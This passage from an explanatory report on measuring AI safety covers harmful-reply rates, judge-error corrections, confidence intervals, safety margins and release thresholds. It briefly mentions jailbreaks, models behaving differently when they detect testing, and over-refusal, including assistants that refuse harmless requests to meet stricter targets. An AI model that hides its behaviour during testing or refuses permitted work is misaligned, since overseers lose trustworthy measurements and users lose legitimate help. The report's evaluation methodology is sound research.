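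With five runs per task, the variance is always 1.25 times *p*(1 − *p*), so an agent that succeeds in four of the five runs scores about −0.25, and so does one that succeeds in three.

The conference version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper instead uses (2*p* − 1)² for each task, which gives 0.36 and 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a calculation mistake in an earlier version. The compendium's formula probably came from that version. Readers can catch mistakes like this by trying the function on a few made-up results.

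### From refusals to exposure

Neither a pass rate nor a severity grade reflects how often users ask for something harmful. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They take refusal rates for 20 models from a benchmark called AIR 2024. The prevalence of each kind of request comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024:

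| Category | Requests per 10,000 queries | Not refused on the benchmark | Exposure per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 15.6% | 0.8 |
| Hate and toxicity | 14 | 14.0% | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 34.7% | 206 |
| Violence and extremism | 79 | 31.8% | 25 |

The model refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but the estimated exposure to sexual content is about eight times as high because users ask for it much more often. In the current version of the paper, the printed values for these two categories match the formula for all 20 models. Yu and colleagues describe the gap between the categories as an order of magnitude. It ranges from about 5 to 14 times across the models.

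They also write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. It does within each category, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for the total. Across the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. But Opus refused less of the sexual content (69% versus 80%), so its total exposure is 200 per 10,000 queries, compared with 137 for Llama. Adding the categories also treats an explicit story and advice on suicide as equally harmful.

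A larger problem is that a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. If the company's assistant refuses 300 of its 400 harmful requests and answers most of the others with safety advice, the formula would use a rate of 25%, although the harmful-reply rate is 3%. For GPT-6-Luna, which often neither refused explicitly nor complied with an attack, the formula's rate is twenty times the harmful-reply rate. The formula can also err in the other direction, counting no exposure when the assistant refuses to talk to a distressed teenager who asks about suicide.

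The two factors also describe different requests. A refusal benchmark contains requests that a model should refuse, but many real messages about sex or violence come from novelists, patients or history students. A model may rightly answer far more of these.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample. They claim only that prevalence can change how people read a benchmark, and that claim holds. But their figures estimate how often a model might answer requests in a sensitive category. To estimate how often the model does harm, the company would need to measure how often it gives harmful replies to real messages.

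### From failures to money

Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to a platform's annual liability for copyright infringement. They start with the number of queries and multiply by the chance of each later event:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{liability}] = N \times P(J)\,P(C\mid J) \times P(F\mid J,C) \times P(E\mid F,C) \times \mathbb{E}[L\mid E,F,C]$$

*N* is the number of queries a year. *J* is a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), *C* a request about copyrighted material, *F* a failure of the model, *E* legal enforcement and *L* the loss. Before rounding, the estimate runs like this:

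| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users sending 10 queries each | 3.65 million queries |
| Jailbreaks about copyright | 1% | All jailbreaks in WildChat | 36,500 attempts |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench | 219 failures |
| Enforcement | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices | 0.44 cases |
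| Loss per case | $31,591 | 202 US damages awards, 2011–2020 | about $13,800 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and estimate a cost of about $10,000 a year, to illustrate how a failure rate below 1% can still cost money. A platform with a million daily users would face about a thousand times that cost.

Two of the probabilities are very rough. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so the 1% counts all of them. It also leaves out people who simply ask for a paywalled article, so the true share could be higher or lower. The enforcement rate assumes that a failure in a private chat is as likely to end in court as an infringement that a copyright holder has found and complained about. This rate seems much too high, since most copyright holders would never see the chat.

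The loss per case of $31,591 is probably too low, because it is an average of the awards' logarithms converted back into dollars. For two awards of $1,000 and $1 million, this method gives about $31,600, but a company that paid both would lose an average of $500,500 per case. Yu and colleagues wanted a typical loss rather than one dominated by rare huge awards, but expected liability requires the ordinary average. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution with the spread they report, that average is about $400,000, and the annual liability is nearer $180,000.

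The loss in a typical year can also be far from the expected value. With 0.44 cases a year, and assuming cases arise independently, the platform would have no cases in about two years out of three, and could lose far more than $13,800 in a year with a case.

Some safety researchers object to this approach. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI systems fail because of complex interactions between people and technology, which a string of probabilities can't capture. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, and then add safety margins.

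The reply is convincing for that limited use, but it doesn't justify putting $10,000 in a budget. By writing out the factors, the company can see that better data on lawsuits and damages would improve the estimate far more than another decimal place on the failure rate.

### One score or several

A composite score combines several measures into one number, and its meaning depends on how the parts relate to the whole. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) explains two ways they can relate.

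In a *reflective* model, an underlying trait causes the parts of a score. Job satisfaction, for example, affects how people answer several survey questions. The answers should correlate strongly, and their shared variation is the best guide to the trait. If two questions give almost identical results, researchers can drop one and lose little. As a check, the lowest correlation between parts of the same score should be higher than their highest correlation with parts of any other score.

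In a *formative* model, the parts define the whole. For example, the quality of a tool for finding software bugs might consist of its accuracy, efficiency and usability. These parts need not correlate and may conflict, so a low correlation is no reason to drop one, and dropping one would change what the score means.

Responses to twenty rewordings of one harmful request plausibly reflect a single tendency, so it makes sense to average their scores. Harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests are better treated as formative measures, which together define the score. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and if the score left out refusals of harmless requests, an assistant that refused everything would score perfectly. A benchmark's average can look reflective when it isn't. Stewart and colleagues found that three tendencies predicted HELM Safety results better than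 one.

A formative score needs weights, which set a policy about what matters. The company's assistant and the competitor with the reverse results tie at 94% only when harmful and harmless requests count equally, and the company's assistant scores higher whenever harmful requests get more than half the weight. Weighting them equally means treating one harmful reply as no worse than one needless refusal, which few people would accept if the reply contained a working recipe for poison gas.

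Giving two measures equal weight in an average doesn't guarantee that they influence the ranking equally. If every product handles between 97% and 99% of harmful requests correctly, but between 60% and 95% of harmless ones, the ranking will depend almost entirely on how the products handle harmless requests.

An average also lets a good result make up for a terrible one. The assistant that refuses everything scores 100% on one measure and 0% on the other, which average 50%. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) and the minimum are both 0%. For the company's assistant, the average and geometric mean are both 94% and the minimum is 91%, so the three methods differ most for the products a buyer most needs to avoid.

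Ralph and colleagues report that leading experts disagree about how to estimate composites, and they advise students not to "invent their own half-baked math" for them. When an experiment's outcome has about five dimensions or fewer, they suggest that analysing each dimension separately may be better.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint that any deterioration violates, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

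Even with safety left out, the average hides uneven progress. In recent models, agents' stated confidence matches their success rates noticeably better, but their consistency has improved little. The predictability component is a Brier score, which rises with accuracy even when calibration stays the same, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy. This would tend to make reliability look better as accuracy rose, so it doesn't undermine their main finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

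A single score is reasonable when the parts reflect one trait, or when one team is making one decision and sets the weights before seeing the results. But readers of a public report have different priorities. A school may care most about the worst reply, while a pharmacy may worry more about refusals to explain which medicines are dangerous together. Both can use a profile that gives the 3%, the 9% and the number of harmful replies at each level of severity, and anyone who wants a single score can calculate one from it.

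## Uncertainty at each step of the chain

The 3% and the 9% come from a single run of a single test. Another run would probably give slightly different numbers, and even a number that stayed the same on every run could be wrong. *Measurement uncertainty* is the range of values that somebody could reasonably attribute to the thing measured. For the harmful-reply rate, this uncertainty starts with the wording of the definition and grows with the choice of requests and the judge's mistakes.

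### Accuracy and precision

*Accuracy* is how close a measured value is to the true one, and *precision* is how close repeated measurements are to each other. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is precise but inaccurate, and so is a judge that always misses the danger of mixing cleaning products.

Metrologists distinguish two kinds of precision. *Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results when the conditions differ, for instance when another team uses its own equipment. Suppose the company gets 12, 10 and 13 harmful replies in three runs, and an outside laboratory that follows the same written procedure with its own judge gets 21. The test has good repeatability but poor reproducibility, and the company couldn't have discovered the poor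 reproducibility from its own runs.

Testers need a reference to check accuracy. For thermometers, the freezing point of water can serve as one. *Traceable calibration* links an instrument to such a reference through a documented series of comparisons. Yu and colleagues found few attempts at this among safety benchmarks. One exception is MEDFAIR, which links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance. Testers usually use an automated judge's label in place of the true value.

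Careful human labels are probably the best available reference for whether a reply is harmful, but comparisons with them often cover few replies. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the judging model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 replies. With so few replies, the long-run agreement could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

### What the definition leaves open

Some uncertainty exists before anyone runs a test, because no definition covers every case. Metrologists call this *definitional uncertainty*. The company's rate is 3% or 5.5%, depending on whether attempts with faulty chemistry count as harmful.

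More testing doesn't remove the difference between the rates under the two definitions. If the company sent 40,000 requests and got the same rates, chance would account for only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but the rates would still be 2.5 points apart. The company can write a more detailed definition or report both rates.

### What 400 requests can show

Even if the company has settled on its definition and the judge makes no mistakes, the 400 requests are only some of those the company could have sent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of similar questions. If many such samples were drawn and a *95% confidence interval* computed from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true rate.

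For a rare event, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate *p̂*, *n* requests and *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 12 harmful replies out of 400, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. The 36 refusals of harmless requests give 6.6% to 12.2%.

The more familiar formula, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

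$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

It gives 1.3% to 4.7%, so its upper end falls below the company's 5% criterion and the Wilson interval's does not. It also breaks down when nothing goes wrong. With no harmful replies in 400, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the company had proved its assistant perfectly safe. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.75% would still get through 400 requests without a harmful reply about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out rates up to roughly that level. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of requests.)

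Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against estimating uncertainty in such small tests with the popular bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test's own results. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Comparisons between products are also uncertain. The rival gave harmful replies to 8 of the same 400 requests, compared with 12 for the company's assistant, a difference of one percentage point. If the company treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points. Suppose six of the requests drew harmful replies from both products, six from only the company's assistant and two from only the rival. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the products on each request, which removes the variation they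 share and narrows the interval to between −0.4 and 2.4 points. This interval still includes zero, so the rival may be no safer.

### Why repeated trials are not new requests

The company could send each request five times and get 2,000 replies for little extra work. But the fifth reply to a request about explosives contains no information about requests that nobody wrote. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

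$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here Var(*x*) is the variance between requests, E[*σ*²] is the average variance between replies to the same request, and *K* is the number of trials. More trials shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two trials cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

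The gain is smaller for the company. In the five-trial example, 10 requests always drew a harmful reply, 20 did so once and 370 never did, for a rate of 3.5%. Those 2,000 replies give three different intervals:

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Variation between replies to the same request | 3.1% to 3.9% |
| All 2,000 replies treated as separate requests | 2.7% to 4.3% |
| Variation between the 400 requests' averages | 1.9% to 5.1% |

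The middle interval is too wide for the rate on these 400 requests and too narrow for the rate on requests like them. Running five trials instead of one reduced the standard error of the second rate by only about an eighth.

Related requests cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for that grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled. If the company wrote its 100 story requests by varying ten plots, it has much less evidence about stories than 100 unrelated requests would provide.

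### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

The first and last rows of the table apply to different questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. The report, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as *AI 800-3*, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. A company needs benchmark accuracy to know whether retraining fixed its 30 troublesome requests, and generalized accuracy to make a claim about harmful requests in general.

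Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared three ways of calculating the result. The simple average takes the mean score over the questions and divides the standard deviation by √*n* to get the standard error. The "regression-free" methods also use averages, but take account of repeated trials and of which kind of accuracy the tester wants. The third is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). A simple version has the form

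$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\theta_i+b_j,\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly, *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, and *b*ⱼ is how easy the item is. The formula resembles the one that Stewart and colleagues fitted to refusals, except that it treats the items as draws from a bell curve, which is what allows the tester to generalise to items outside the test.

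NIST's *New Report*, an online summary with results for GPQA-Diamond, shows that the accuracy estimates hardly varied by method, but their intervals did. The simple average gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but repeated trials made them narrower, and the GLMM made them narrower still. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the test, but nobody can confidently say it would do better on similar questions.

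The GLMM can also separate inconsistency from difficulty. The models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get the same table problems right or wrong every time, but they were less consistent on each logic problem, and the logic problems varied less in difficulty. If a model's harmful replies follow the first pattern, the company can look for the requests that cause them and fix those failures. If they follow the second, almost any request might occasionally get a harmful reply.

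Safety testers have begun to use such models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate term for each prompt because the study sent the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions. The bell curve is a questionable assumption for the company's test, since 370 of its 400 requests never drew a harmful reply. A larger assumption is that the items are a random sample from some wider set. In the company's test, "similar requests" means roughly the requests that the same testers might have written on another day.

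### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes don't cancel out, even if it makes few of them. *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and *specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of harmless ones that it labels harmless. If the true rate is *r*, the judge will report on average

$$q = Se\cdot r+(1-Sp)(1-r)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

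$$r=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the company's 3% becomes 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Only about four of the 12 replies it flagged would be harmful. The other eight would be false alarms, since 2% of almost 400 harmless replies is about eight.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7%, because false alarms outnumber missed cases, and too low when the true rate is above that. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, the raw rate will be about 37%. Raw scores therefore make a safe product look less safe than it is and a very unsafe one look safer.

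The company doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, so it has to estimate them from replies that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\hat r)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\hat r^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people labelled. If the company used 100 of each, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 4.7%. When harm is rare, nearly all of the judge's contribution to the uncertainty comes from the specificity term. Labelling 1,000 harmless replies instead of 100 would therefore lower the upper end to about 3.8%, while labelling additional harmful replies would make almost no difference. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labelling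 between the two groups.

With only 12 flagged replies, it is simpler for the company to have people read them all. That removes the false alarms, and the company can spend its labelling budget on finding what the judge missed among the other 388.

### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the judge is better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero, and if they add up to less, a higher observed rate produces a lower corrected rate. Even with a better-than-chance judge, the result is negative whenever the observed rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take zero as proof that the behavior never occurs. The rival's 8 flagged replies out of 400 are exactly 2%, the same as the judge's false-alarm rate,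 so its corrected rate would also be zero.

At these rates, a small error in the judge's specificity greatly changes the corrected rate. If the specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the company's corrected rate doubles to 2.2%, and if it is 0.97, the rate falls to zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by *J*, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/*J*², so a judge with a *J* of 0.3 gives a standard error about three times as large as one with a *J* of 0.88, other things being equal.

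Mistakes can be more serious when comparing models. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be estimated once and reused to correct scores on a new set of replies if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. Fiedler tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the reply. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In this kind of situation, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In a simulation with a large enough gap in *J*, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

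Lee and colleagues' condition is probably too optimistic for safety tests, given the evidence that some judges treat related models differently. The company's test also contains too few labelled harmful replies to estimate the judge's sensitivity, so the company might collect more by switching off the filter. Those replies could well be more blatant than the ones that get past the filter, which would make the judge seem better at catching harm than it is. It is safer to label some replies from each product under the conditions of the test.

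Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

$$\hat r=\bar Y_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{all}}-\hat q_{\text{labelled}})$$

The first term is the rate people found in the replies they labelled. The bracket is the difference between the judge's rates on all the replies and on the labelled ones, and *λ* sets its weight. For a poor judge, *λ* should be near zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed more dependable as the judge got worse, but it needs labels for each model.

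Judge scores still need correction when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many common measures of agreement, the risk of false positives from raw judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias towards one product can look like a clear result.

### Doubt about a single label

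A judge usually returns only the word "harmful" or "harmless", which doesn't show how close the decision was. The standard *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) is little help because its methods are for quantities, and a label has no mean or standard deviation. The one GUM document on categories covers conformity assessment, where somebody measures a quantity, such as the mercury in a water sample, and checks it against a limit.

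Researchers at the UK's National Physical Laboratory therefore proposed a framework for labels that come from machine learning, which the journal *Metrologia* published. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, express the uncertainty as a probability for each possible label. They list five sources of it:

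- errors in the data that the classifier learned from;
- inputs that don't contain enough information to settle the label;
- the choice of one type of model over another;
- imperfect estimates of the model's parameters;
- errors in the new data to which somebody applies it.

A tester can summarise the probabilities in one number, which should be zero when one label has a probability of 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. The most common choice is entropy, here scaled to run from 0 to 1 for *K* labels:

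$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_K p_k$$

Suppose a judge chooses between "harmful", "partly harmful" and "harmless". It gives one reply probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both replies get the label "harmful" with 60% confidence, so a simpler statistic based only on the top probability would be the same for both. The normalized entropy is 0.61 for the first reply and 0.87 for the second, which is higher because all three labels have some probability.

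Bilson and colleagues also show how to carry the probabilities into later calculations, which could matter more to the company than any summary. If the judge labeled 388 replies "harmless" with a probability of 0.97 each, counting the labels would give no harmful replies among them. The probabilities imply about 12, which would double the company's count.

That holds only if the judge is well calibrated. Bilson and colleagues applied the framework to classifying land cover from satellite data and detecting an irregular heartbeat with wearable devices, two tasks where people can check many labels. Their heartbeat method used a neural network and did not model the five sources separately. The probabilities that language models assign to words are less reliable, and Yu and colleagues warn against treating them as calibrated.

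### From counts to derived measures

A derived measure carries the uncertainty of all its inputs, and some functions magnify it. The company's risk score of 0.01 combined ten low-severity replies with one medium and one high. The high-severity reply, which might easily not have occurred, contributed a quarter of the score. Without it the score would have been 0.0075, and with a second one it would have been 0.0125.

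When an estimate multiplies several factors, the least certain one tends to dominate the uncertainty of the result. Yu and colleagues estimated copyright liability using a typical loss of $31,591 per case. A loss two standard deviations higher on their logarithmic scale is about $2.9 million.

Scores for repeated success are especially unreliable when they are estimated from a few trials. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful reply each time. Five trials will probably produce no harmful replies, and a tester who concludes that the rate is zero will predict that 60 trials would produce none either. The actual chance of 60 harmless replies in a row is about 30%.

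*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured such errors on sets of tasks with many more trials available for checking. Estimates for 60 attempts based on five trials were wrong by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. A method that first estimates how success rates vary across all the tasks reduced the average error to between 1 and 7 points. For scores covering no more attempts than there were trials, the simple calculation was better on two of the three datasets. The improved method can't supply missing evidence, so a company that cares about the sixtieth attempt should test some requests 60 times.

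### What benchmark developers do about uncertainty

Yu and colleagues found that developers acknowledged uncertainty in the results of 198 of 210 safety benchmarks (94%), but typically only in a disclaimer. Those who do more mostly work on the reliability of the judges, by taking a vote among several or reporting how often annotators agree. Some give 95% confidence intervals or worst-case bounds. Only a few repeat whole runs or vary the prompts, which costs more.

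Most of the safety benchmarks report a single figure for each result, and 89% (186) use a fixed set of test data. Without a record of what could vary at random, readers can't tell a small improvement from noise. The problem extends beyond safety. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

An uncertainty interval would show the difference between a test with 40 requests and one with 40,000, while the disclaimer "results may vary" is equally true of both. Disclaimers still have some value, since they can mention sources of uncertainty that no formula covers.

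### What intervals leave out, and safety margins

The methods above quantify uncertainty from chance, from the choice of items within a known population, and from errors that somebody can check against better labels. They can't show whether the company defined harm badly or its testers overlooked a whole type of request. They also don't account for changes in behaviour when a model detects that it is being tested or when the company releases a new version. If a deployed assistant serves teenagers in long conversations but the test used single requests from adults, the 1.7% to 5.2% interval may not contain the rate in deployment, even if the company calculated the interval carefully.

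Engineers often respond to this sort of ignorance with a *safety margin*. A builder who expects a beam to carry one tonne may choose one that can carry three. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar multiplier for AI to allow for gaps in coverage, differences between test and use, and instability in the model. They would base it on how much risk a field tolerates, or on experts' estimates of how much worse failures could get after release. With a multiplier of 3, the company would plan for a harmful-reply rate of 9% instead of 3%.

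They also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This is a sensible precaution, but the bound doesn't always hold. The company's 3% was too high because it included false alarms, and the public may send much milder requests than the testers did.

Choosing the multiplier is harder. Builders can learn from load tests and a long record of collapses, but AI developers have little evidence of how test results relate to harm after release. A multiplier of 3 is therefore mostly a judgement, and the company should publish it separately from the measured rate so that readers can substitute their own. Large margins also have a drawback, because a company can often meet a stricter target by making its assistant refuse more harmless requests.

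A margin also covers only the harm that the company measured. If the company's definition of harm leaves out encouragement to self-harm, tripling the count of chemistry instructions won't account for it.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus* that current measurement of AI risk generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. More than 100 conference participants gave feedback on the document, which sets out research priorities. For the company, the most useful improvement would probably be to compare its test results with a sample of real conversations after release, which would give it some evidence for choosing the multiplier.

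## Indicators and the criteria for a decision

The company needs more than a measured rate of 3% to decide whether to release its assistant. The rate becomes an indicator only when the company applies its analysis model and decision criterion to answer its original question. It should fix the question, model and criterion before the test, because a manager who has already seen 12 harmful replies can set the limit high enough to allow them.

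The company set its 5% limit in advance but didn't say whether the limit applies to the measured rate, 3%, or to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 5.2%. The same test result could therefore be used to justify either releasing the assistant or holding it back.

### Which value has to meet the limit

If the measured rate counts, the assistant can give up to 20 harmful replies to 400 requests. If the upper end of the interval counts, it can give only 11, so it missed the limit by one reply. The choice matters most for assistants whose true rate is fairly near 5%. Assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and the requests are unrelated, the chances of passing are:

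| True harmful-reply rate | Measured rate must be at most 5% | Upper end must be at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 3% | 99% | 46% |
| 6% | 23% | 0.2% |

A company that uses the measured rate will release nearly a quarter of the assistants whose true rate is 6%. If it uses the upper end, it will release almost none of them, but it will also reject more than half of the assistants whose true rate is 3%, which is within the limit.

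A larger test makes both mistakes less likely. With 30 harmful replies to 1,000 requests, the measured rate is still 3%, but the upper end of the interval falls to 4.3%. The company could therefore release the assistant if the whole interval is below 5%, reject it if the whole interval is above 5%, and otherwise send another 600 requests. It also has to fix the number of extra requests in advance, because if it adds 50 at a time and stops as soon as the assistant passes, a bad assistant has many chances to pass by luck.

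### What each mistake costs

If the company wrongly passes the assistant, the public gets more harmful replies than the company considers acceptable. If it wrongly fails the assistant, it loses time and money, and people go without a useful product. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

$$P(r>5\%\mid \text{data})\times C_{\text{wrong pass}} \;<\; P(r\le 5\%\mid \text{data})\times C_{\text{wrong fail}}$$

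where *r* is the true rate and *C* is the cost of each mistake. If the company considered every rate equally plausible before the test, the 12 harmful replies leave a probability of about 3.5% that the true rate is above 5%. Releasing is then the better choice unless a wrong pass costs more than about 28 times as much as a wrong fail. If a needless delay costs $100,000, the company should release the assistant when a wrong release would cost $1 million and hold it back when it would cost $5 million.

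About 2.5% of the probability lies above the upper end of a 95% interval, so using that upper end amounts to choosing a ratio of roughly 39. That ratio is probably too strict if the harmful replies are rude jokes and far too lenient if they are instructions for a nerve agent.

OpenAI made a cautious choice of this kind with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI counted this doubt against the model, much like judging a model by the upper end of an interval. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the finding and described some drawbacks of this caution. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expected the extra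 checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems.

Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off with Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its safety tests, describes a temporarily wider margin against *jailbreaks* while the company works to reduce false alarms.

### Linking an indicator to a claim

A company usually needs several indicators and has to know what follows when one fails. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects this argument to measurements that continue after the system enters service.

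In this scheme, *measures* are directly observable facts about the system, its surroundings or its development. *Metrics* are values computed from measures or other metrics. An *indicator* is a metric with a threshold and an *exposure*, which is the period or number of events over which the threshold applies. Exposure is a useful addition to the ISO/IEC/IEEE chain, which has no separate place for it. After release, for example, the company could set a limit of 10 harmful replies in every 10,000 conversations it samples.

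Denney and Pai link each indicator to a claim in the safety case. For the claim that a company's filter stops most harmful replies, the indicator would count the ones that get through. When the count exceeds the threshold, the company knows which part of its argument has failed.

Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position, and the accident to avoid is running off the side. If the target is at most one such accident per million taxi operations, the matching indicator sets the same limit. But the operator would need about three million operations without an accident to be confident of meeting the target. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for *barriers*, the safeguards that stop a fault from becoming an accident. These fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

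One barrier disengages the neural network when the aircraft can no longer rely on it, for instance because something obscures the runway markings. Denney and Pai derive its indicator like this:

1. In 32 flight tests, the barrier failed 8 times, which gives an estimated reliability of 75% with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points.
2. They add one standard deviation and treat a reliability of 82.5% or more as confirmation that the barrier works at least as well as it did in the tests.
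3. They turn this into a limit of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway without crosswind.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily a threshold can be set badly. Eight successes in 10 is 80%, which is below the 82.5% that the limit is supposed to represent. Ten operations are also too few, because a barrier that was still 75% reliable would miss the target 47% of the time, and one that had deteriorated to 60% would meet it 17% of the time.

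In the next part of the example, the operator lets the neural network stay engaged longer to fit more aircraft onto the runway. The barrier now fails 4 times in 10 operations. Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement, because counting against the operator's relaxed version would hide the effect of relaxing it.

Adding these results to the flight tests lowers the barrier's estimated reliability to 71%. The estimated chance of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, but the risk category is still "low". If the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 per 100,000, which exceeds the accepted level even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening *practical drift*. Their prototype software uses only the best estimate of each probability, so an operator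 would still have to decide whether to judge the risk by the best estimate or an upper bound.

### The thresholds that AI developers set

AI developers use indicators in their *frontier safety frameworks*, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explain that these indicators should come in pairs. If a measure of risk, such as a dangerous capability, reaches its threshold, a measure of control, such as the strength of the safeguards, must reach its own. If it can't, the developer should pause.

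Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. The scores are partly subjective and cover what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the wording can have legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

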